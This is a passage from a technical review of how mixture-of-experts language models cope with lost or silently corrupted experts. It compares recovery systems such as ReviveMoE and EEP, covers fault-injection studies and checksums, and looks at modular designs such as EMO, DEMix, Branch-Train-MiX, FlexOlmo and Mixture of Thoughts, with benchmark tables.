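| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.760 | 0.584 | 0.791 |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 0.647 | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 0.868 | 0.864 | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
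| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.811 | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.447 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.433 | 0.429 |
| **Average of all ten** | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.631 |

Losing 1/32 of the experts hardly changed the average score, whichever way Li and colleagues chose them. Scores fell by about one point on MMLU and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but gains on GSM8K and the science questions offset those losses. No score fell by more than 1.4 points.

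Removing the half of the experts that the model used most for GSM8K cut its score on that test by five sixths. With half the experts removed, its RACE score fell only from 0.447 to 0.433. Guessing on RACE's four-option questions would score about 0.25, so the score had room to fall further. RACE is a reading test that supplies the relevant facts in a passage and requires only a choice of answer, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution.

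The columns for the most-used experts don't form a damage table, because each test ran only with its own set missing. The last column is closer to one row of such a table, because every test ran with the same loss. All ten scores fell, by between 1.8 and 11.8 points.

The gap between the last two columns shows that usage matters when half the experts are removed. The GSM8K score fell to 0.111 without the most-used half, but only to 0.523 without every second expert. This is compatible with Engmann and colleagues' finding that usage is a poor guide to single experts, because the most-used half does much more of the total computation even if the busiest expert for one token matters no more than the others.

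The difficult case is also milder than it could be, because Li and colleagues ranked expert numbers by their total usage across all layers. Experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so a busy expert in layer 10 may share its number with idle ones elsewhere. Masking the most-used experts in each layer separately would probably do more harm.

### Why DeepSeek V3 kept working while DeepSeek-R1 collapsed

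DeepSeek V3 tolerated the loss of eight experts from every layer, 464 in all. But DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture, almost stopped giving usable answers when Su and colleagues removed ten super experts.

*ReviveMoE* doesn't report whether the 464 masked experts included any of the ten super experts, and they may not have. Five of the ten are shared experts, which masking the router's choices can't remove. If V3 has the same super experts as R1 and the other five are spread at random, masking 1/32 of the experts would miss all five about 85 percent of the time. Masking every second expert would probably have hit at least one of the five, yet the average fell by only 0.052. Either losing a few super experts isn't enough to cause a collapse, or the shared ones matter most.

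Masking may also do less harm than the zeroing Su and colleagues used, because a substitute expert keeps the layer's output closer to its normal size. The substitute probably can't produce the extreme values that later layers rely on, though.

The type of test probably explains more of the difference. Nine of the ten tests for V3 ask the model to choose among given answers, and V3's score fell most on the exception, GSM8K. R1 collapsed on tests that require long chains of reasoning. Dong and colleagues' results support this explanation, because R1 lost far more on their mostly demanding tests without a random half of its experts than V3 lost here without every second expert. The finding that a model can safely lose 1/32 of its experts therefore applies to short answers and may not hold for long ones.

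Li and colleagues note that operators usually make spare copies of the busiest experts, so rarely used experts may have no copy. Some super experts are rarely used, so copying only the busiest could leave the most important experts unprotected.

### A system that won't run with experts missing

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, reject masking as a way to recover. They argue that a model with experts missing is no longer the intended model. Their system, EEP, resumes only when three conditions hold:

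- the processors send data only to processors that still work
- at least one working processor holds each expert
- the prepared instructions on each processor match the new arrangement

Each GPU waits up to one second for an expected signal from another GPU before treating it as failed. EEP then works out a new arrangement of experts and gets the missing weights from the fastest available source. Some experts are already on the right GPU, and others can be copied from another GPU. If no GPU still has a copy, EEP fetches the weights from a backup in the servers' ordinary memory. For DeepSeek-V3, this backup takes up about 167.5 gigabytes on each of four servers.

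After one processor failed, EEP paused for 11 seconds, then ran with reduced capacity while the failed processor restarted on its own. Adding it back caused a second pause of 8 seconds. The system was within 95 percent of its original speed after 52 seconds, whereas a full restart kept the model unavailable for 348 seconds. Unlike ReviveMoE, EEP drops requests in progress, so users' programs have to send them again.

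EEP works with SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) describes a related test of DeepSeek V3.2 on 32 GPUs, with 256 extra copies of experts. The table shows the results as the number of failed GPUs rose.

| Failed GPUs | Interruption (seconds) | Tokens per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 5,552 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 5,265 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 4,480 |
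| 16 | 6.2 | 2,825 |

The limit of 16 GPUs follows from the space available. With 256 experts and 256 copies per layer, each of the 32 GPUs has room for 16 experts, so 16 GPUs can hold one copy of every expert. The model then runs about half as fast as it did with one GPU missing, but its answers should be as good as before.

This is close to how a well-built group of separate services fails. The loss reduces capacity but not the quality of the work. Storing all the copies takes memory, and a pause still affects every request, whichever experts it uses. vLLM (2026), another program for running language models, can now add or remove processors without restarting, and its developers describe this as a building block for similar recovery.

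ReviveMoE's results support masking when the loss is small and the answers are short. For a reasoning model, EEP's stricter rule seems safer until someone tests long answers with experts missing.

### Learning@home leaves out experts that don't answer

Researchers designed a mixture of experts to tolerate missing experts well before today's large models. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) describes Learning@home, a system for training large networks on volunteers' home computers connected over the internet. Ryabinin and Gusev expected 5 to 20 percent of the computers to fail at least once a day. A layer in Learning@home therefore leaves out a missing expert instead of waiting for it, and scales up the other gate weights so that they still add up to one.

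Learning@home handles a missing expert differently from both zeroing and masking. In the earlier example, the layer adds 0.731 E1 + 0.269 E2 to the residual stream. If expert 1 doesn't respond, zeroing leaves 0.269 E2, masking brings in expert 3, and Learning@home adds 1.0 E2. The layer keeps its normal total weight but relies entirely on the experts that responded.

Ryabinin and Gusev trained a language model this way with 256 experts in 16 layers, using four experts in each layer and a failure rate of 10 percent. If the failures were independent, only about one input in 850 received outputs from all 64 of its experts (0.9⁶⁴). The model trained successfully, and the failures slightly improved its results. They suggest that leaving out experts at random kept the model from memorizing its small training set.

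Ryabinin and Gusev expected that training a model to cope with losing experts would give the experts overlapping skills, so that others could fill in for a missing one. DeepSeek V3 had no such training. But the overlap only helps when an expert returns nothing. Ryabinin and Gusev warn that one expert returning wrong outputs, whether by accident or through tampering, could compromise the outputs of the whole network.

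### When an expert returns wrong numbers

Hardware faults can produce wrong numbers without the system detecting them. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) call this silent data corruption in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They study it in training, where such faults can look like harmless noise or cause sudden jumps in the loss.

In a running model, a fault may corrupt an expert's stored weights or one of its calculations. A wrong weight affects every token the expert processes until someone reloads the weight, whereas a wrong calculation happens once. A single flipped bit (a 0 that becomes a 1, or the reverse) can cause either fault.

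The size of the error depends mostly on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores each number as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and ten bits for the digits. Flipping the last of those ten bits changes a weight by at most 0.1 percent. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a weight of 0.02 by 65,536, to about 1,311.

Nothing in the layer catches an expert's wrong output, because the router sets the gate weight before the expert runs. A small gate weight reduces an error of ordinary size but not a NaN ("not a number"), the value computers return for undefined calculations such as 0/0, because any number multiplied by NaN is NaN. One NaN in a token's vector spreads to the whole vector at the next normalization step, which divides every number by the vector's length. In the next attention layer, it spreads to every later token that can attend to the damaged one.

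A NaN at least makes the answer obviously unusable. A large but finite error can leave the model writing fluent text that is wrong.

Errors can also outlast the fault because the key-value cache stores their effects. When an expert in layer 10 returns a wrong vector for a word in the prompt, layer 11 and the layers after it store numbers computed from that vector. The model reads these numbers again for each new token of its answer, and they stay wrong even after the expert is repaired or a brief fault passes. Some serving programs, including SGLang, also reuse the cache when several requests start with the same text, so the error could reach requests that arrive after the repair.

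Other requests are much better protected. The model never mixes vectors from different requests, even when an expert processes their tokens together. A request that never uses the faulty expert, and doesn't share a damaged cache, gets exactly the answer it would have got without the fault. The fault is contained for these requests, but they are few. If DeepSeek V3 used its experts evenly, one expert would process one token in 32. About 20 percent of texts with 50 tokens would avoid it, but only 4 percent of texts with 100 tokens.

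When a machine holding experts stops, it interrupts every request, but the failure is visible and a copy can repair it completely. If the machine keeps running but computes wrongly, requests continue without interruption and errors build up in most of the longer texts it handles.

### Do faults in experts do more harm than faults in routers?

Researchers study such faults by deliberately changing numbers in a working model and comparing its answers with and without the change, a method called fault injection. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the weights and calculations of three open models on 13 tasks, with one fault per run. The models always picked the most likely next token, so any change in an answer came from the fault.

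Mixture-of-experts models can tolerate some faults. A fault in an expert's weights has no effect on a token if the router doesn't choose that expert for it. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a fault in a random weight has about a 6 percent chance of affecting a given token. In a dense model, a faulty weight is used for nearly every token. The advantage shrinks over a long answer, though, because the model eventually uses most of its experts.

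The router was much more sensitive, but it contains less than 0.1 percent of the parameters, so a random fault rarely hits it. DeepSeek V3's routers have about 106 million parameters, or 0.016 percent of the total.

A flipped bit in the router can do more damage than sending tokens to the wrong experts, since random routing in one layer lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy by only about one point. If the flip makes one expert's score enormous, the softmax gives that expert almost all the weight for every token where the score is large enough. The layer then effectively has one expert, which receives text it never learned to handle. A faulty router can affect every token in its layer, including those that a single faulty expert would never receive.

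Huang and colleagues found that faults did more harm while the model was reading the prompt or producing its first token than later in the answer. This makes sense because a fault during reading damages the stored context used for the whole answer, and a wrong first token becomes part of the text that the model continues.

The effect of a fault may also depend on where in the expert it occurs. Huang and colleagues found that steps that expand a vector dampen errors, while steps that shorten it amplify them. An expert in Mixtral expands the vector and then shortens it, while the smaller experts in OLMoE do the reverse. If the finding applies to single experts, the most vulnerable step comes last in Mixtral and first in OLMoE.

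Other studies add some evidence but give few numbers about single experts. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that a model can look resilient to bit flips when judged by accuracy, even though the text it writes has become much worse. The damage was greater on tasks with complex reasoning. Both findings resemble what happens when a model loses experts, where long answers break down first.

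*MoE-Compression* (2025) tested errors of limited size, like those from compressing an expert's weights. These errors did the most harm in the middle layers and sometimes improved accuracy in the deep ones. In OLMoE, by contrast, missing experts did the most harm in the last layer. But the errors are of different kinds. A compressed expert still gives roughly the right output, a missing one gives none, and a flipped exponent bit can produce an output far outside the normal range.

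*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* reports that using only a few experts filters out noise and makes a model more robust than a comparable dense one. This noise is in the inputs and the model's internal signals. An expert that the router leaves out can't pass the noise on, but this doesn't protect the model when a chosen expert causes the error.

Nobody has yet shown how large errors in individual experts affect skills as different as arithmetic, law and French in the same model. The closest work is the OLMoE test in *Bridging Brains and Models*, which covered only two language skills and fairly mild corruption.

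### Checking an expert's output

The systems that recover from stopped machines do not handle wrong outputs, which require other methods. Sun and colleagues exclude silent data corruption from the faults EEP handles, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a failed machine stops or becomes unreachable. Li and colleagues say that ReviveMoE detects only obvious failures and would miss a processor that has only slowed down.

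Huang and colleagues propose protecting the most vulnerable steps with checksums. An expert mainly multiplies tables of weights by vectors, and a common checksum for this computes the result's total in two ways and compares them. Suppose the table has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the vector is (1, 1). The correct result is (3, 7), which adds up to 10. Multiplying the table's column totals, 4 and 6, by the same vector also gives 10. If a fault changes the result to (3, 9), its total is 12 and no longer matches. When engineers compute the column totals from weights they know to be good, the check also catches weights that change later.

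The check takes little computation, because it adds only one row to a table with hundreds or thousands of them. Computers round their results, so the check has to allow small differences, and it can miss small errors as a result. Huang and colleagues also suggest generating the first token of each answer twice and comparing the results, since errors at that point do so much harm. This catches brief faults but not a wrong weight, which gives the same wrong answer both times.

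An operator could also check for faults by sending some tokens to an expert and its spare copy on a different processor, then comparing the outputs. A clear difference would show that one of the two is faulty, but the operator would need a third copy or a checksum to tell which.

After a failed check, the system could treat the faulty expert as missing and either switch to a copy or mask it. It would also have to discard the key-value cache of every conversation that used the expert since the last successful check. ReviveMoE already rebuilds the cache from the text when it moves a conversation to another processor. Rebuilding removes the errors stored in the cache, but any wrong words the model has already written stay in the text.

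## Can experts be trained so that they fail separately?

Experts can be trained to fail separately to some extent. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model that can lose three quarters of its experts and still do almost as well in a chosen subject. Containment also requires the model to keep working in other subjects when one subject's experts fail. Few researchers have tested that, even in models assembled from separately trained experts.

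### How EMO groups its experts

In a standard model, the router chooses experts for each token independently, so a single document can use nearly all of them. During training, EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so this restriction encourages experts to form groups by subject, even without document labels.

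Each layer has 127 experts that the router can choose and one shared expert. Training handles each document in four steps:

1. The program draws a pool size, d, at random between 8 and 127.
2. For every token t, the router gives each expert i a probability pₜ(i). The d experts with the highest average probability over the document's T tokens form the pool.
3. The router sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
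4. Each token uses the eight experts with the highest remaining probabilities, which also serve as gate weights.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

pool = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σ pₜ(i), with the sum running over the document's tokens

new pₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), with the sum running over the experts j in the pool.

For example, a layer might have four experts and use one per token, with a pool of two experts for a two-token document. The router gives the experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for token 1, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for token 2. The averages are 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, so the pool contains experts 1 and 2. Token 2 would use expert 4 in a standard model, but in EMO it has to use expert 2, with a weight of 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

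The random pool size matters because a model trained with one size works well only at that size. In a shorter training run with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 36.6 percent on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6 percent with all of them. When training used random pool sizes, the score rose steadily from 33.7 percent with 8 experts to 38.1 percent with all of them.

Load balancing works against the pool rule if its penalty is calculated over only a few documents. Wang and colleagues calculated it over many more, so the model could use all its experts evenly overall while each document used only some of them.

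### How well a subject does with few experts

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard model with the same structure on the same text. For each of 16 subject areas in MMLU, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on sample questions, kept the top ones in every layer and deleted the rest. A single sample prompt containing worked examples was enough to choose a good subset.

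EMO lost about 1 point with 25 percent of its experts kept and about 3 points with 12.5 percent kept. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively. It scored 42.4 percent on MMLU when intact, so a 15-point drop would leave it at about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The researchers also took a standard model that had already trained on a trillion tokens, then added the pool rule for a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The table compares the two versions.

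| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K | Rule added late, MMLU | Rule added late, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 12.0 | 42.3 | 13.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.8 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 | 38.8 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 32.1 | 7.3 |

With 32 experts, the late version lost 3.5 points on MMLU, more than EMO but much less than the standard model. Developers may therefore be able to make an existing model more modular without training a new one.

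Part of the standard model's collapse could come from its gate weights. If the router divides its probabilities among 32 experts instead of 127, each chosen expert gets a larger weight than it had in training. EMO was trained with rescaled weights at every pool size. But the gap between the models remained after the researchers trained the small subsets further, so the weights are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

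The pool rule lowers most scores slightly when all the experts are present. EMO scored 12.0 percent on GSM8K, against 13.9 for the standard model, and 57.9 against 59.7 on a group of five tests that require written answers. It was 0.8 points behind on both MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and a group of nine multiple-choice tests, but 0.4 points ahead on MMLU.

Both models are weak at mathematics. In other models that lost experts, long chains of reasoning broke down first, but EMO can't yet do such reasoning well enough for these tests to show whether its design helps preserve it.

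### Why a sufficient subset doesn't prove containment

The deletion tests suggest that EMO can answer law questions with only 32 of the 128 experts in each layer. If so, an operator could load just those 32, and a fault in any of the other 96 couldn't affect the answers.

They don't show how well the full model would handle law if the maths experts failed, because the two subjects may share experts. Giving each of the sixteen subjects its own 32 experts would take 512 experts per layer. EMO has 128, so the average expert belongs to four subjects' subsets. If the subsets were random, any two would share eight experts on average.

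Unrelated subjects probably overlap less than that. Wang and colleagues compared the routing of 24 kinds of web page, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical patterns. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in the later layers, so a fault in an early layer would probably affect more subjects than one in a later layer.

EMO also has a group of experts that processes the first token of every document. If these experts have a similar role to super experts, their failure could damage every task. The deletion tests would probably not reveal this, because every sample prompt has a first token, so the subset of experts kept for each subject would tend to include this group.

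A direct test would be to delete the maths subset from the full model and measure its performance on the other 15 subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that apps for children could switch off the experts linked to gambling or adult content, which would be practical only if the rest of the model kept working.

### Repairing one group of experts

Wang and colleagues also tried updating part of EMO on its own. They retrained a 32-expert subset and put it back in place of the original experts. The full model then did better than before but not as well as the retrained subset alone, possibly because its router could again send tokens to experts that had not been retrained. The researchers call the test preliminary and give no scores, so it doesn't show whether the update harmed performance on other subjects.

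*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies the same idea to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Developers can add a subject, or improve the model's ability in one, by training a single expert. But post-training also has to adapt layers that all the experts share, which earlier designs kept frozen. If developers upgrade the model that the experts started from, they have to retrain every expert.

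### DEMix gives each subject its own expert

Older designs assign subjects to experts from the start. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Every layer had eight experts, and each training document went to the expert that matched its label. For new text, the model mixes the experts and gives more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far.

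Gururangan and colleagues switched off one expert at a time and measured perplexity on the kind of text it was trained on. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of models that had never trained on that kind of text, so most of what the model had learned from each kind seems to be in the matching expert. But they warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model forgets the text, because the attention layers and embeddings were also trained on all eight kinds.

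This test didn't cover the other seven kinds of text, but another experiment gives an idea of the harm to them. The researchers ran each kind of text through its own expert alone, as if the other seven were missing. In the largest model, average perplexity was 13.8, compared with 13.4 for the mixture. Perplexity stayed at 6.7 for court opinions and rose most for Reddit comments, from 28.1 to 30.6.

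In DEMix, unlike in EMO, no two subjects share an expert, so if each expert can handle its subject alone, the damage from losing one is contained to that subject. If the model loses its medical expert, it can still process court opinions with the legal one. This works only if the operator knows what kind of text the model is reading.

The mixing rule might also limit the harm from a corrupted expert, because an expert that starts to predict the text badly gets less weight. But Gururangan and colleagues did not test corrupted experts.

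### Branch-Train-MiX joins the experts and trains them together

In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) separately trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. A failure at this stage stops only one training run. They then combined the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model as four experts, averaged the other weights, and trained the combined model as a whole.

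That last stage makes the experts depend on shared parts again. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during it, the average score hardly changed. They conclude that joint training mainly adapts the attention layers and the router, which serve all the experts.

No experts were removed, but one version had no load balancing, so its router stopped using the code expert. The table compares this version with the usual one.

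| Test | Code expert in use | Code expert idle |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.4 | 19.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| ARC-challenge (harder science questions) | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Only the programming score fell, which is consistent with a contained failure, but the rest of the model could adapt during 10 billion tokens of training, and the maths expert took over much of the work. As a separate model, the maths expert had scored 25.0 on HumanEval, almost twice the original Llama 2's score.

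### FlexOlmo can drop an expert without retraining

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let organizations contribute to a model without sharing their data, and withdraw later. Each organization starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model, copies its feed-forward networks, and trains the copy on its own data alongside the frozen originals. It also trains one row of the router, a vector that determines which tokens the router sends to the new expert.

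The combined rows form a complete router, so the assembled model works without joint training. Briefly training the router on public data improves the model slightly. To remove an expert, an operator deletes its networks and its row.

Experts can be trained in different places, but each must be trained alongside the same public model for them to work together. Without the public model in training, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8, and its maths score fell from 51.5 to 19.3.

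The final version has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. Shi and colleagues removed the news expert and reran their tests. News writing got worse, while performance on unrelated tasks remained "largely unaffected". They show these results in a chart without exact figures.

This is the kind of test that EMO lacks, but it covers only one expert, and the model may not depend much on that expert. The table compares the public model with the full version.

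| Test | Public model alone | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 35.7 | 46.4 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 60.4 |

The public model was already good at news writing, and adding all seven experts raised its score by less than 5 points. Removing the maths expert would be a harder test. A model trained only on the maths data scored 45.6 on BBH and 15.8 on programming, both far above the public model's scores. Losing the maths expert might therefore also harm reasoning and programming.

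The gain on MMLU seems to depend on several experts. The combined model beat the public model by 4.5 points, but none of the seven separately trained models beat it by more than 0.6 points. Losing any of the experts behind the gain could reduce it.

FlexOlmo has a fallback that ordinary mixture-of-experts models lack. If all seven added experts were lost, the public model would remain. Its scores are in the table's middle column, so an operator knows in advance how well it would perform.

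A corrupted expert would be much harder to contain. FlexOlmo uses four of its eight experts for each token, so the average expert processes half of all tokens in every layer. The public expert probably processes more, since the router often sent it tokens from every kind of text.

### Seven whole models in place of small experts

*Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) uses complete language models as experts. The pool contains seven frozen open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, including one trained for maths and one for Chinese. For each question, a router picks three models, and the one with the highest score writes the answer.

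Each model has its own attention layers and its own residual stream, but the system still has three common parts:

- a prompt encoder, which turns the question into a vector for the router
- the router itself
- attention weights in eight interaction layers, through which the answering model reads the internal vectors of the other two

Each model also has small adapters that convert its vectors to a common format. A fault in the encoder or the router could affect every question, and a corrupted model could pass wrong vectors to the model that generates the answer.

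Fein-Ashley and colleagues removed each model in turn, without retraining anything, and repeated all five tests. The table below shows the loss on each test after each removal, in percentage points.

| Removed model | MMLU | GSM8K (maths) | CMMLU (Chinese exams) | ARC-challenge | HumanEval (programming) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
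| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Zephyr-7B-Beta | 1.19 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| Chinese-Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Dolphin-2.6-Mistral-7B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama-3-8B | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 1.45 |

The average loss across the seven cases is 1.01 points. The paper reports it as 0.57 points, but that is the loss for Mistral-7B, the smallest of the seven.

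Every removal lowered all five scores slightly, and the losses did not match the models' specialties. Removing the maths model did less harm to maths than to MMLU, and removing the Chinese model did the least harm to the Chinese exams. This suggests redundancy rather than containment.

Another experiment in the same paper contradicts this table. When Fein-Ashley and colleagues ran the system with six models, again without retraining, it scored 46.50 on HumanEval, compared with 54.08 for all seven. Its other four scores fell by 0.19 to 2.15 points. Any pool of six lacks exactly one model, so one row of the table should show the same 7.58-point loss on HumanEval, but the largest loss there is 1.73. If the six-model result is right, losing a model can harm one skill far more than the others.

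The researchers also trained a version in which the answering model can't read the others' vectors, so a corrupted model could spoil only the answers it wrote itself. This version's average score was 58.06, about 2.5 points below the full system's 60.53.

### How the designs compare

The five designs differ in how much the experts have in common, but their removal tests differ even more. Only the FlexOlmo and Mixture of Thoughts tests removed one working expert and then measured performance on other tasks. No test made an expert return wrong outputs.

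| Design | What stays common | What the researchers removed | What happened to unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | Attention, router, one shared expert, residual stream | All but the chosen subject's experts | Not tested; the chosen subject lost about 1 point with 25% of experts and 3 points with 12.5% |
| DEMix | Attention, embeddings | One subject's expert | Not tested directly; average perplexity was 13.8 instead of 13.4 when each kind of text used only its own expert |
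| Branch-Train-MiX | Attention, router, residual stream | Nothing, but the code expert went unused in one version | Four other scores rose by 0.2 to 4.8 points, after training that let the model adapt |
| FlexOlmo | Attention, public expert, residual stream | The news expert | Little change |
| Mixture of Thoughts | Prompt encoder, router, attention weights in the interaction layers | One of seven whole models | All five scores fell by 0.45 to 1.73 points, though a second experiment found a larger, more uneven loss |
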